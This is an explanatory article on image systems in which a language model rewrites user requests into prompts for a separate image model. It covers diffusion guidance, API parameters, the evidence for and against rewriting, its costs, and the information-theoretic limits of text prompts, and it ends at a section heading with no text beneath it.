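# Language models that write the instructions for a separate image model: how the design works, and how to evaluate and control it

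## How a request becomes an image in a two-model system

In a two-model image system, one AI model writes the instructions for a picture and another makes the picture. The user's request (whatever they typed or uploaded, plus the surrounding conversation) goes first to a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Developers call this model a rewriter, a prompt enhancer or a revision layer. "Translator" describes it well enough, since it turns the request into instructions for the image model. These instructions are called the revised prompt.

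OpenAI's developer documentation gives an example in which the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt keeps the cat and the hug, then continues, "The otter is wearing an orange scarf." It ends by describing both animals as "cute and friendly" and specifying a "warm, heartwarming style".

The request was ambiguous, since the scarf could belong to either animal. The language model gave it to the otter, as most readers probably would. But a user who had pictured the cat in the scarf will get the wrong picture, even though the image model correctly followed a clear instruction.

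The translator added the cute style without any ambiguity to resolve. The request doesn't mention cuteness or mood, and a user who wanted a deadpan wildlife photograph now has a prompt that works against that. The translator kept everything the user specified: the two animals, the cat's coat, the hug and the color of the scarf. The rewritten prompt still leaves much open, including the setting, framing and time of day, which the image model has to fill in. Any detail of the finished image may therefore come from the user, the translator or the image model, and the picture alone doesn't show which.

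This is a sample from a manual, with a placeholder where the image's identification number would go. It shows what a revision looks like, but it isn't evidence of how often OpenAI's models add a style that nobody requested.

### From the request to a tool call

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. It produces sentences by repeating this prediction. It can also produce a short structured message that names another program and the inputs to run it with. Software around the model recognizes the message, runs the program and returns the result. Developers call this a tool call, and in a two-model system the image model is the tool.

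OpenAI offers this through its Responses API, an interface through which one program uses another. The developer names a language model, GPT-6 Astra in most of the examples, and adds an image generation tool that uses a particular image model. The language model then decides whether to generate an image in response to a message, unless the developer forces it to. The API returns a record with the image and, in a separate field, the revised prompt.

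The conversation matters as much as the latest message. OpenAI's *Image generation*, the main guide for developers, follows the request for the cat and the otter with "Now make it look realistic". Sent alone to an image model, that sentence would be close to meaningless because it doesn't mention the cat or the otter. The need to connect "it" to the earlier picture is one of several reasons for having a translator.

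Developers can also skip the language model. OpenAI's Image API passes a prompt to an image model that the developer names directly. OpenAI recommends this API for generating a single image from a single prompt, and the Responses API for conversations in which the user keeps editing the image. The Responses API costs more because OpenAI bills for the language model's tokens as well as the image.

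### From the prompt to a picture

The first component of an image model, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers the model can calculate with. It splits the text into tokens and gives each one a long list of numbers. In modern encoders, those numbers also depend on the neighboring words, so "orange" gets different numbers in "an orange scarf" than in "an orange in a fruit bowl". The rest of the image model works from these lists.

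In a diffusion model, the rest is mainly a network for estimating noise. To train it, engineers take a captioned picture and mix in random noise:

noisy image = a × picture + b × noise

When a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, the image is slightly grainy. When a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, almost nothing of the image is left. The engineers give the network the noisy image, the noise level and the encoded caption, and the network estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between that estimate and the noise they added. After training on a very large number of captioned images, the network is good at separating the noise from the image when it is given a description of what the image shows.

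Generation starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a portion of it, and the process repeats on the result. Early rounds settle the broad layout, and later ones fill in fine details such as fur and whiskers. Most current systems work on a compressed version of the image and expand it into pixels at the end.

Left at that, a diffusion model tends to follow its prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, engineers leave out the caption for some of the examples, so the same network learns to make an estimate with a prompt and without one. During generation, the program computes both and exaggerates the difference:

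**guided noise estimate = e(x, no prompt) + w[e(x, prompt) − e(x, no prompt)]**

Here x is the current noisy image, e is the network's estimate, and w is the guidance strength. The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the estimate. If w is 0, the prompt has no effect, and if w is 1, the formula gives the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Values above 1 deliberately overshoot that estimate. Suppose that at one point in the image the estimate is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. A w of 1 gives 0.30, while a w of 5 gives 0.20 + 5 × 0.10, or 0.70.

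Four things that a person can vary have quite different effects on this process:

- The prompt changes the second estimate, and through it the direction of every step.
- The seed is a number that starts the random number generator, so it determines the initial noise. A new seed with the same prompt gives a different composition, with the otter perhaps on the other side. The same seed with the same model, settings and software should give the same picture again, or very nearly.
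- The number of steps changes how finely the program divides the route from noise to picture. Too few leave a crude or smeared image, while extra steps beyond a certain point take time and alter little. Standard guidance runs the network twice per step, so thirty steps mean sixty passes.
- Guidance strength changes how hard the process pushes towards the prompt. Raising it usually gives a closer match and less variety from one seed to the next. Very high values tend to produce harsh contrast and garish color.

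The prompt in the formula is the revised prompt. Guidance therefore amplifies the effect of "heartwarming" as well as the effect of the scarf, at every step, and nothing in the arithmetic separates the user's words from the translator's. (The effect is not a neat sum over words, since the encoder processes the prompt as a whole.)

Not every current image model works exactly this way. Black Forest Labs describes its FLUX.2 dev as a flow matching transformer with 32 billion parameters. In flow matching, the network estimates the direction of travel between noise and picture instead of the noise itself. Guidance works the same way, with that direction in place of e. OpenAI's GPT Image models before gpt-image-2 differed more. OpenAI says they began by producing "specialized image tokens", pieces of an image that a model can predict one after another, much as it predicts words. A square image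 used 272 of these tokens at low quality and 4,160 at high. OpenAI's wording suggests there could be a later stage that turns the tokens into pixels, possibly by diffusion, but its guide doesn't describe one.

### What crosses the interface

The image model receives the revised prompt and settings, which together make up the generation parameters. The table lists the main parameters for OpenAI's image tool with the GPT-Image-2.5 models.

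| Parameter | Possible values | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Free text | The translator; in a direct call, the developer |
| Size | Width × height in pixels, or auto | The developer, or a model under auto |
| Quality | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max, or auto | The developer, or a model under auto |
| Background | Transparent, opaque, or auto | The developer, or a model under auto |
| Format and compression | PNG, JPEG or WebP; compression of 0–100% for the last two | The developer; PNG is the default |
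| Action | Generate, edit, or auto | The developer, or the image model under auto |

The last column doesn't list ordinary users because they can set these values only if the developer has provided a control for them. Otherwise they can only ask in words, which may not work. For example, if the developer has fixed the size at 1024 × 1024, asking for a panorama can change what the picture shows, but the picture will still be square.

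According to OpenAI, when size, quality or background is set to "auto", "the model" selects the best option for the prompt. The tool's documentation does not specify whether this is the language model or the image model. The Image API has the same auto values, and the developer calls no language model there, so the choice must happen somewhere on the image side. If this is also true in the Responses API, the choice depends on the revised prompt, and a phrase added by the language model could change the shape of the image as well as its content. OpenAI is more specific about the action setting, where the GPT Image model can choose between making a new image and editing one already in the conversation. A developer who forces an edit when there is no image to edit gets an error.

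Settings and prompt can also disagree. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises users who want to cut a product out of its photograph to request an isolated subject in the prompt and also set the background parameter to transparent. An image model can paint the gray-and-white checks that editing programs display behind a transparent image, and the guide warns that a drawn checkerboard "is not transparency". Camera terms are a milder case. Writing "50mm lens" in a prompt affects how the picture looks, but there is no lens setting, and OpenAI advises treating such terms as cues for appearance.

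A request may also include reference images, or a mask that marks the region to change. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, masking with the GPT Image models is "entirely prompt-based": along with the mask, the system sends the model additional instructions, which the user did not write, and the model may not follow the mask's exact shape.

None of OpenAI's lists of output options includes a seed, a number of steps or a guidance strength, which makes such a system harder to test. Software for running open diffusion models, whose trained weights anyone can download, commonly lets users set all three. With such a model, an experimenter can hold the starting noise fixed, change one word of the prompt and attribute the difference to that word. Through OpenAI's interface, the same experiment mixes the effect of the word with random variation, so the experimenter has to generate many images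 with each prompt and compare the groups.

The nearest substitutes, the quality and complexity settings, are coarser. Quality trades detail against time and cost, and OpenAI cautions that the same quality label doesn't imply the same quality or speed across models. GPT-Image-2.6, released in November 2026, added the complexity setting, which controls how much the image model plans before it renders. It has three levels and defaults to high. OpenAI suggests the lower levels for small edits, such as changing a sign, because more planning can introduce unwanted changes. Some interpretation of the request therefore happens inside the image model, after the translator has finished.

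Hosted versions of other companies' models have similar controls. RunComfy, which rents out access to image models, describes settings for aspect ratio, resolution and file format on its page for FLUX 3 Image, along with an option to expand the prompt. An image costs from $0.055 at the lowest resolution to $0.68 at the highest, so the person or model that chooses the resolution also determines the price.

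### Four arrangements

A translator in front of an image model is one of four common ways to get from a request to a picture.

| Arrangement | What guides the picture | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim prompt to an image model | The user's own words | FLUX.2 dev on one's own computer, with no rewriting step |
| Translator plus image model | A revised prompt and settings | OpenAI's image tool in the Responses API |
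| Language model as text encoder | Numbers from inside a language model | FLUX.2 |
| Native image generation | The conversation itself, with no written prompt in between | GPT-4o image generation, as OpenAI introduced it in March 2025 |

The second and third are easy to confuse because both use a language model to process the prompt before the image is made. A translator writes a new text, which a person can read and compare with the request. A language model serving as a text encoder instead passes its internal numbers to the image model. These may well capture the meaning of a complicated sentence better than those of a smaller encoder, but they leave no revised prompt to inspect.

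FLUX.2 is an example of the encoder arrangement. According to AlternativeTo's *Black Forest Labs releases Flux 2 image models with open weights* (2025), it joins a 24-billion-parameter image-and-text model from the French company Mistral to the transformer that generates the picture. A personal blog post, joshuaberkowitz.us' *FLUX.2 Ushers in a New Era of Scalable Image Generation*, identifies the Mistral model as the text encoder. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent with each other.

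A system can also combine these arrangements. Black Forest Labs says that FLUX.2 dev "benefits significantly" from prompt upsampling, its name for having a language model expand the prompt beforehand. A developer who follows that advice uses a translator followed by a language-model encoder. OpenAI's GPT Image line began as native image generation, with GPT-4o handling both the conversation and the picture, but in the Responses API a separate language model now revises the prompt before a GPT Image model receives it. The arrangement therefore depends on the route, the sequence of models and checks that a given request passes through, and you can't identify it from the image model's name alone.

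The image can also come before the writing. When a developer asks for an SVG, a file that describes a drawing as editable shapes, OpenAI's system first creates an ordinary reference image. A second model, which OpenAI calls the authoring model and bills separately, then uses that image to write the SVG file.

### Which design is in use, and on what scale

Public documentation for the main products of late 2026 is uneven. OpenAI documents that a language model rewrites the prompt in its Responses API, and it names the field that contains the revised prompt. It describes no such rewriting for the Image API. The Image API is therefore the closest option OpenAI offers to sending a prompt to the image model verbatim, though an undocumented rewriting step could still exist.

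It is harder to tell which design ChatGPT itself uses, because these guides are for developers and cover the API. index.vn's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode* reported that the version launched in April 2026 can research and plan an image before drawing it, using reasoning from OpenAI's O-series of models. The plan could be text that a language model passes to a separate image model, or it could stay inside a single model, and a user watching the picture appear cannot tell which.

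Google's main competitor to ChatGPT Images 2.0 is Nano Banana 2, which Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* identifies as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Product names are poor evidence of how a system turns a request into an image, as the GPT Image models show. The Gemini name, shared with Google's language models, might suggest native generation, but it doesn't establish whether a separate model rewrites requests in any particular Google app.

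Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing how it was designed or trained. Black Forest Labs released the weights of FLUX.1 but no official technical documentation of its architecture or training, so Greenberg (2025) had to reverse-engineer the design in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*. Open weights made that possible, but outsiders have no comparable way to examine a model available only through an API.

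In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT Images and the API. By November 4, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported 4 billion a week. The later figure explicitly includes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the earlier one does not mention, so some of the increase may come from a wider count. OpenAI did not break down either total by route, so nobody outside the company can say what share of the images began with a prompt that a language model had rewritten.

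## Reasons to put a language model in front of an image model

Putting a language model in front of an image model takes time, costs money and adds words that the user didn't write. Developers have five main reasons for doing it anyway. Some would hold however good the image model became, but others apply only because the image model is weak. A developer who adds a language model only for the latter reasons could end up paying for it needlessly after upgrading the image model.

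### Short requests and long captions

The first reason goes back to DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers of image models used to take most of their training captions from the web, and many of those captions are bad. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) shows a photograph of a bathtub whose web caption is "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Even accurate captions tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the number and position of objects, their colors and any writing in the picture. A model trained on these captions has few examples from which to learn to follow such details.

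OpenAI's solution was to build a captioner, a language model that writes a new caption for an image from a numerical summary of it. The team then trained it further in two versions, one for short captions and one for long ones. The short caption for the bathtub describes it as white and modern, standing on a wooden floor. The long one has several sentences and mentions three hanging lights, a large window and a potted plant.

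To compare the captions, the team trained three otherwise identical image models. One used only the original captions, one used 95% short machine-written captions, and one used 95% long ones. They generated 50,000 images with each model and measured how closely the images matched the text. Both models with machine-written captions did slightly better than the first on the original captions and much better on long ones. When the team varied the proportion of long captions, the 65% mix did so much worse that they dropped it midway. Among 80%, 90% and 95%, a higher proportion always did better. DALL-E 3 itself used 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones, which helped keep the model from depending on quirks of the captioner, such as always ending with a period.

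This created a new problem because image models do poorly on input that differs from their training data, and a five-word request is very different from a paragraph of description. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4, its main language model at the time, lengthen each request to between 15 and 80 words. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) announced the image model as a component of ChatGPT.

Betker and colleagues tested prompt lengthening on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. They generated four images per prompt, and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images judged each one against the original short prompt.

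| Image model | Correct with short prompts | Correct with lengthened prompts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

DALL-E 3 gained the most, as you'd expect if its long training captions were the cause. But the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because DALL-E 3 differed from the other two models in many ways, and those models gained too. Some DrawBench prompts are deliberately garbled, and GPT-4 turned one that begins "A smafml vessef" into a small vessel on a serene lake, correcting the spelling as well as adding length. In the team's earlier test, the model trained on long captions had shown no disadvantage on the original captions.

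*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later provided better evidence by training image models on public data while changing one design choice at a time. Training on long captions produced a stronger model than training on short ones, but the model underperformed on short prompts. Rewriting the prompts with a language model reduced this problem.

Mismatch also arose with older versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, because they responded best to strings of keywords. *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhan, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes rewriting as translation from "user languages" into "system languages". In its example, a request for a hamster resembling a horse becomes a prompt that also asks for an anime style and names the artist Lisa Frank.

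A language model that expands prompts can't make up for something the image model never learned from its training captions. DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of", and Betker and colleagues attribute this to a captioner that was itself unreliable about where objects were.

### Length and information

In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance's Seed research group found that making training captions longer does very little by itself to improve an image model. They captioned the same images in 15 ways and trained a separate image model on each set of captions, with the same starting model and amount of training. Three sets were ordinary prose of increasing length that stated the same facts. The other twelve were structured prompts, which are files with labeled fields for the scene, each object, its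 position and its relation to other objects.

The team needed a measure of how much a caption reveals about its image. One of the two they used is called grounded perplexity gain, or GPG:

**GPG = sum over content tokens of [log p(token | image, earlier tokens) − log p(token | earlier tokens)]**

Here p is the probability that a separate model, which accepts both images and text, assigns to the next token of the caption. A token adds to the total if the image makes it easier to predict. The word "green" adds little in "The grass is green", since it is a good guess without the image, but it adds more in "The third chair is green".

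Across the 15 sets, the image model's error at the end of training fell almost in a straight line as GPG rose:

**error = 0.4549 − 0.0000845 × GPG**

The correlation was −0.984. The second measure, which checks the attributes in a caption against those in the image, gave a similarly close fit. Making the prose longer barely changed the error, but adding fields to the structured prompts reduced it. The team trained each model only once and started them all from the same base model, so the constants probably don't apply elsewhere, and the ranking of caption types is the more useful result.

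The gains also appeared in finished images. As the average structured prompt grew from 447 tokens to 1,374, the score on GenEval2, a test of prompts that combine several objects and attributes, rose from 46.8 to 57.7. On a stronger image model, the full structured system scored 72.5. A control system with the same images and training budget but ordinary prose scored 56.2. (The structured prompts differ in content as well as organization, so this doesn't show that the file format itself matters.)

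The first lesson for someone designing a translator is to add words only when they specify something about the picture. Chen and colleagues gave five existing open models increasingly long prose descriptions, and every model ended up making worse images than it had from its shortest description.

The results also suggest that the mismatch between what users type and what an image model was trained on can be permanent. Users won't type a 1,374-token file with coordinates for every object, so an image model trained on such files will always need a language model to convert their requests into that format. Its developers have accepted this dependence in return for better training.

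Other developers are trying to narrow the gap by training the image model differently. *SeFi-Image* (2026) instructs its captioner to write both a short and a dense caption for every training image, in English and Chinese. *Lens* (2026) uses only dense captions, of up to 500 words. A developer can test whether a particular image model has this gap by lengthening some prompts without adding any facts. If the images improve, the translator is compensating for the training captions.

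### Working out what a request implies

Some requests don't name the thing to draw. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the report on an open image system, gives the examples of "the animal that lays eggs and produces milk" and the result of 7 × 8. The answers, a platypus (or an echidna) and 56, have to be worked out before the drawing starts. A text encoder processes the prompt in one pass, whereas a translator can write out intermediate steps and then put only the answer in the revised prompt.

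The same applies to pictures that depend on background knowledge. According to the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), the ERNIE-Image model without a translator often draws the requested subject but misses its structure, for example by leaving the working incomplete on a page of mathematics. A small translator with 3 billion parameters helps, and a larger one helps more where the task needs reasoning or knowledge. These findings are based on selected examples, however, and in Boogu's comparison a translator with 122 billion parameters did worse than one with 27 billion.

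Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, ran the experiment that best separates this reason from the first. They divided prompts into those that only need more detail and those that require the system to infer content, such as "a cherry tree in winter", which calls for bare branches but doesn't mention them. They then tried to train the image model's text encoder to do the translator's work, so that images could be generated without a translator.

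Their method freezes the network that makes the picture and trains the encoder until the plain prompt steers each denoising step in the same direction as the rewritten prompt would. It also reserves spare positions after the prompt and trains the encoder to fill them with the numbers for words the translator would have added, such as "bare" and "snow-covered". The scores below are the percentage of a prompt's requirements that the images meet, as judged by another AI model.

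| Image model | Detail: plain prompt | Detail: with translator | Detail: retrained encoder | Inference: plain prompt | Inference: with translator | Inference: retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 69.3 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 37.7 | 50.8 | 43.0 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 85.3 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 47.4 | 61.8 | 52.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 76.9 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 42.0 | 61.6 | 53.4 |

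On prompts that only need detail, the retrained encoder matches the translator on two image models and recovers most of its gain on the third, so here the translator seems to be making up for a weakness in the original encoder. On prompts that need inference, the retrained encoder recovers only 38% to 58% of the gain. The translator also helps the two newer image models more than the older one on these prompts, which suggests that better image models aren't making translators redundant.

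The remaining gap may not be permanent. Abdulrahman and colleagues say that longer training, which they couldn't afford, might close more of it. Other researchers give the image model access to a language model's knowledge without using a separate program to write the prompt. *Mural* (2026) connects the two models internally, and in *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) the text encoder itself reasons and rewrites the prompt. So there's a good case that image systems will keep needing a language model's reasoning, but a weaker case that a separate program has to supply it as a written prompt.

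A system can understand a request and still produce the wrong picture. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that mention something without asking to see it. When a prompt described a coach "as fierce as a tiger", Google's Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Eight systems made this kind of mistake on 41% to 73% of images. Those rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers kept most of the prompts only after seeing a model fail on them.

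Rewriting the prompts helped only partly, and mostly when the translator dropped the troublesome word. It can do that for the tiger by describing a stern face instead. A letter that the viewer should see only from behind is harder, because the prompt has to mention the letter. The translator is working around a weakness of the image model, which gives a word the user merely mentioned almost as much weight as one the user wants drawn.

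### Follow-ups and other languages

Image models traditionally don't use earlier prompts, so the language model has to rewrite a follow-up such as "make it like the last one" as a complete prompt.

In a worked example from OpenAI's 2023 instructions to GPT-4, the user first asks for a man holding a sword, and the sample answer describes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding a blade that glows blue. When the user then says "make the light red", the answer repeats the whole description with a red glow. The image model receives a complete prompt, so it needs no memory. But the new picture will match the old one only in the details that the text mentions, so the man keeps his white hair but probably gets a different face.

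Newer image models need this help less. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of stories that users build up over several requests, lists gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-image-preview among the systems that retain earlier instructions and images. Resolving "it" is therefore a workaround for image models without memory. A developer can check whether a newer model still needs it by sending follow-up requests, with the conversation attached, both through the translator and directly to the image model. The test should include requests that refer to something other than a picture, such as "illustrate the second option you suggested", because a model may keep track of its own images but still handle a long written discussion badly.

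A language model can also help when nearly all of the image model's training captions were in English, because it can turn a request in Swahili into an English prompt. If the captions covered the user's language, translation may be unnecessary. Boogu-Image-0.1 handles both Chinese and English, and on one benchmark its rewriting step raised the base model's overall score by 2.6 points with Chinese prompts and 2.7 with English ones. The gains were nearly equal, so they did not come from closing a gap between the two languages. Both languages are very well resourced, so this result is little evidence of how much rewriting would help with Swahili.

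Text meant to appear in the picture needs to be handled separately. A translator that puts the whole request into English may also translate the words on a shop sign that the user wanted in the original language.

### Replacing one model at a time

With two separate models, a team can upgrade one without changing the other. Chen and colleagues kept the image model fixed and tried six versions of the Qwen3.5 language model as translators, none with special training for the job. On GenEval++, which tests whether images match their prompts, the score rose from 46.4% with the smallest version to 86.8% with the largest. The gap is this large partly because the smallest version often got stuck repeating itself before it had produced a valid structured prompt.

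Separating the two models also lets a developer match the cost of each request to its difficulty. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that its fast and slow image models often produce nearly identical pictures, although their costs can differ by a factor of 50 to 100. An agent, which is a language model that can choose among tools, sends easy requests to the fast model and hard ones to the slow one. *Talk2Image* (2025), a system for creating and editing images over several turns, likewise uses a language model to interpret the user's intention and lets developers plug in different models to carry it out.

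In practice the two models are less independent than the diagram suggests. Boogu's designers argue that each image model needs its own translator, because each learned from a different style of caption. A prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. The translator in *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) is trained with rewards for prompts that a particular image model can carry out. This probably improves the results, but replacing the image model may then require retraining the translator.

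Abdulrahman and colleagues found the same trade-off inside the image model. An encoder they trained alone also worked in two larger image models with the same design, where it kept 73% to 88% of the benefit on prompts needing detail. When they trained the encoder together with the picture-making network, it no longer transferred on its own.

The ability to replace either model separately doesn't depend on any weakness of the image model, so this advantage can last as image models improve. But a company can do this only if the prompt format stays stable. It can check whether the models are interchangeable by swapping one, leaving everything else unchanged and repeating the evaluation. If the new combination scores below the old one even though the new model is better by itself, the two original models were tuned to each other.

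### A readable place to apply rules

Because the revised prompt is readable text, a program can search it and a company can store it with the finished image. Boogu's designers use this step to detect and rewrite unsafe requests, and call it an "interpretable first line of content moderation". The same step can enforce milder rules, such as always using a company's brand colors. Structured prompts also make small changes easier. Chen and colleagues could edit one field, such as an object's position, and keep much of the rest of the picture.

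A more capable image model doesn't weaken this reason and may well strengthen it, since it would follow a harmful prompt more accurately. Designs that have no written prompt lose the checkpoint. Abdulrahman and colleagues warn that their retrained encoder doesn't reproduce any filtering a translator performed, so a company that removes the translator needs other safeguards.

Every request must pass through the translator, which won't happen if customers can also call the image model directly. Someone must also still check the picture, because the text records only what the image model received.

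### What the extra step costs

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. Abdulrahman and colleagues' smallest image model takes 4.29 seconds per image on one data-center processor. A translator with 32 billion parameters makes the whole process 1.64 times as long, adding about 2.7 seconds. One with 8 billion parameters adds about half a second and keeps 66% of the larger one's gain on prompts that need inference. These delays don't shrink when the image model gets faster. If the image took only one second, the large translator would nearly quadruple the wait.

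Repeated checking takes even longer. Chen and colleagues let their translator revise its prompt up to eight times, each time after a judging model had criticized the picture. The revisions raised the picture's coherence score from 7.6 to 8.3 out of 10. The process took 2.3 rounds on average, with three calls to the judging model in each round.

A translator also adds a source of randomness. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can produce a different revised prompt each time. Fixing the image model's seed then no longer reproduces the picture unless the developer also saves and reuses the revised prompt.

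Yet a single revised prompt tends to give less varied pictures. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) compared long prompts with versions cut to their first one or three sentences, using six seeds for each. Longer prompts gave less diverse images on every model tested, because each added detail rules out some possible pictures. If the system writes one prompt and changes only the seed, a user who asks for four options may get four versions of one idea, so it would be better to write four different prompts.

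The drawback users are most likely to notice is unwanted detail. The blog post *Two Examples of Features* describes a request for a statue thinking, made when ChatGPT still sent prompts to DALL-E. ChatGPT's revised prompt specified a pose like Rodin's *The Thinker*, weathered stone and a peaceful outdoor setting. OpenAI's own sample instructions from 2023 add even more. A user asks for a frog playing dominoes, and the example answer dresses the frog in a jacket and jeans and makes its opponent an elderly raccoon.

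Evaluations can easily miss this. In the DrawBench test of DALL-E 3, the judge had instructions to ignore objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned, so the raccoon wouldn't have lowered the score. A high score shows that the requested things are present, but the image may also contain many things that the prompt didn't request.

To limit the damage, Boogu's designers propose that a translator leave a clear prompt essentially unchanged. ChatGPT did this in the blog post's other trial, where it passed a detailed description of a statue to DALL-E unaltered. The designers are too optimistic in saying that under this rule rewriting "can only help and never hurt", because the translator still has to judge which prompts are clear. A short prompt may be vague, or it may come from an illustrator who left the background open on purpose.

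### When to use a translator

Conditions that favor a separate translator:

- Most requests are short, indirect or dependent on earlier conversation, and tests show that the image model can't handle them directly.
- The image model learned from long or structured captions that users won't write themselves.
- The company expects to change image models often and can afford to adjust the translator each time.
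- Staff need a written record of each instruction, or a point at which to change it.

Conditions that favor sending the prompt directly, or using a design without a separate translator:

- Users are specialists, or other software already writes complete prompts.
- The image model is so fast that the translator would account for most of the wait.
- The work requires exact repetition, and the system can't save and reuse revised prompts.
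- The translator mainly adds detail, and the developer is able to retrain the image model's text encoder instead.

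## What a written prompt cannot carry, and designs that pass more than text

A translator can make a request clearer, but it can't put everything the user supplied into words. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a child and asks for a portrait of that child as an astronaut. If the image model receives only text, the translator has to describe the face, and the portrait may be excellent but look like a different child. Information theory sets an exact limit on how much information about the user's input can reach the image model through the prompt. The translator can still add knowledge that the user never supplied, which makes the limit easy to misread.

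### The limit

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much one thing reveals about another. I(request; image) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the request that disappear, on average, when you see the image. (One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.) When the image depends on the request only through the revised prompt, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

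**I(request; image) ≤ I(request; revised prompt)**

To see why, split what the prompt and the image together reveal about the request in two different ways:

I(request; prompt) + I(request; image | prompt) = I(request; image) + I(request; prompt | image)

The vertical bar means "when you already know". If you already know the revised prompt, you learn nothing more about the request from the image, because the other things that shaped the image (the image model's weights and the random starting noise) don't depend on the request. The second term is therefore zero. The last term can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

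In practice this means that the image can't reflect a difference between two requests unless the revised prompt reflects it too. If the translator describes two different children as "a girl of about eight with curly brown hair", the image model receives the same input for both. A better image model would draw a more convincing girl, but it couldn't recover either face. (Settings such as size also reach the image model, so "revised prompt" here strictly means all the generation parameters.)

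### Why the translator can still add knowledge

The inequality limits what the image can reveal about the request, not how accurate the picture can be or how much outside knowledge it can reflect. When a user asks for the result of 7 × 8, a good translator writes "56". The revised prompt carries less information about the request, since the user might have asked for 28 × 2. The picture is still better, because many image models can draw a 56 but can't do the multiplication.

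Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that accounts for what the recipient is able to compute. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the recipient, and let f[X](Y) be the probability that method f gives to the true answer Y after seeing X:

H(Y | X) under V = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any method in V achieves

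**usable information from X about Y = H(Y) under V − H(Y | X) under V**

The main example is encryption. In the ordinary sense, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because unlimited computation could recover the original from it. For a reader who can't break the code, the usable information is close to zero, and decrypting the message increases it.

A translator does something similar for an image model. If the image model can't multiply and treats 100 numbers as equally likely answers, the prompt "7 × 8" gives it no usable information about which number to draw, while "56" gives it log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

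Xu and colleagues describe this as violating the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, says it does not. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality still holds for ordinary mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity that processing can increase. A translator can also add facts that were not in the request, such as what a platypus looks like. These facts come from its training data, and the inequality does not limit them.

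### Comparing a prompt with a photograph

The gap between text and pictures looks enormous in raw bits. Take a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and an uncompressed color photograph with 24 bits per pixel:

prompt: 100 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 1,660 bits

photograph: 1024 × 1024 × 24 ≈ 25 million bits

The photograph has about 15,000 times as many bits as the prompt. The prompt's figure is a maximum that assumes every sequence of tokens is equally likely. Real prompts are mostly grammatical sentences, so they carry less information.

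But the photograph's figure greatly overstates what a prompt needs to convey. Neighboring pixels are usually similar, so compression can shrink a photograph a lot with little visible change. More importantly, users don't care about most of the remaining detail, such as the position of each blade of grass. If an image model without a prompt would produce an acceptable picture once in a billion attempts, about 30 bits are enough to select the acceptable ones. A short typed request also fits easily in a 100-token prompt. The limit matters mainly when the request includes a picture or a conversation about pictures.

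Even for faces, a prompt can carry enough bits, since 33 would be enough to give each of the about 8 billion people alive a unique number. But the number would help only if the image model had learned which face it belonged to. Celebrities' names can work somewhat like this. For anyone else, the prompt has to describe the face itself, and English has few words for details such as the exact curve of an eyelid.

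Layouts have a similar problem. Recording the edges of 20 objects to the nearest pixel takes about 800 bits, which is well within the limit. But unlike the structured prompts described earlier, ordinary prose rarely includes such measurements.

Information losses accumulate over successive edits. If each new picture comes from a written description of the previous one, the inequality applies at every step, so the fifth picture can't contain more information about the original photograph than the fourth did, and it will usually contain less.

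Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, tried to measure this loss. They used a Gemini image model to generate an image from each of 150 prompts in a public dataset. They then asked a Gemini language model to "Describe the Image" and gave each description to the same image model to generate a second image. By their measures, 99.3% of the second images differed substantially from the first in appearance, and 91.5% lost significant structure.

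These percentages don't show how much of the loss came from the text, because new starting noise also changes the picture and the four-stage procedure doesn't include a second image from the original prompt for comparison. The examples are more informative. One original prompt asked for a digital painting of an ancient Mediterranean shrine and named four artists. The description runs to hundreds of words and covers the pottery, the waves and a distant sailboat, but it never mentions the artists or that the picture is a painting. Naming the medium would have taken two words, so part of the loss came from what the language model left out rather than from a limit of language.

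### Sending pictures along with the text

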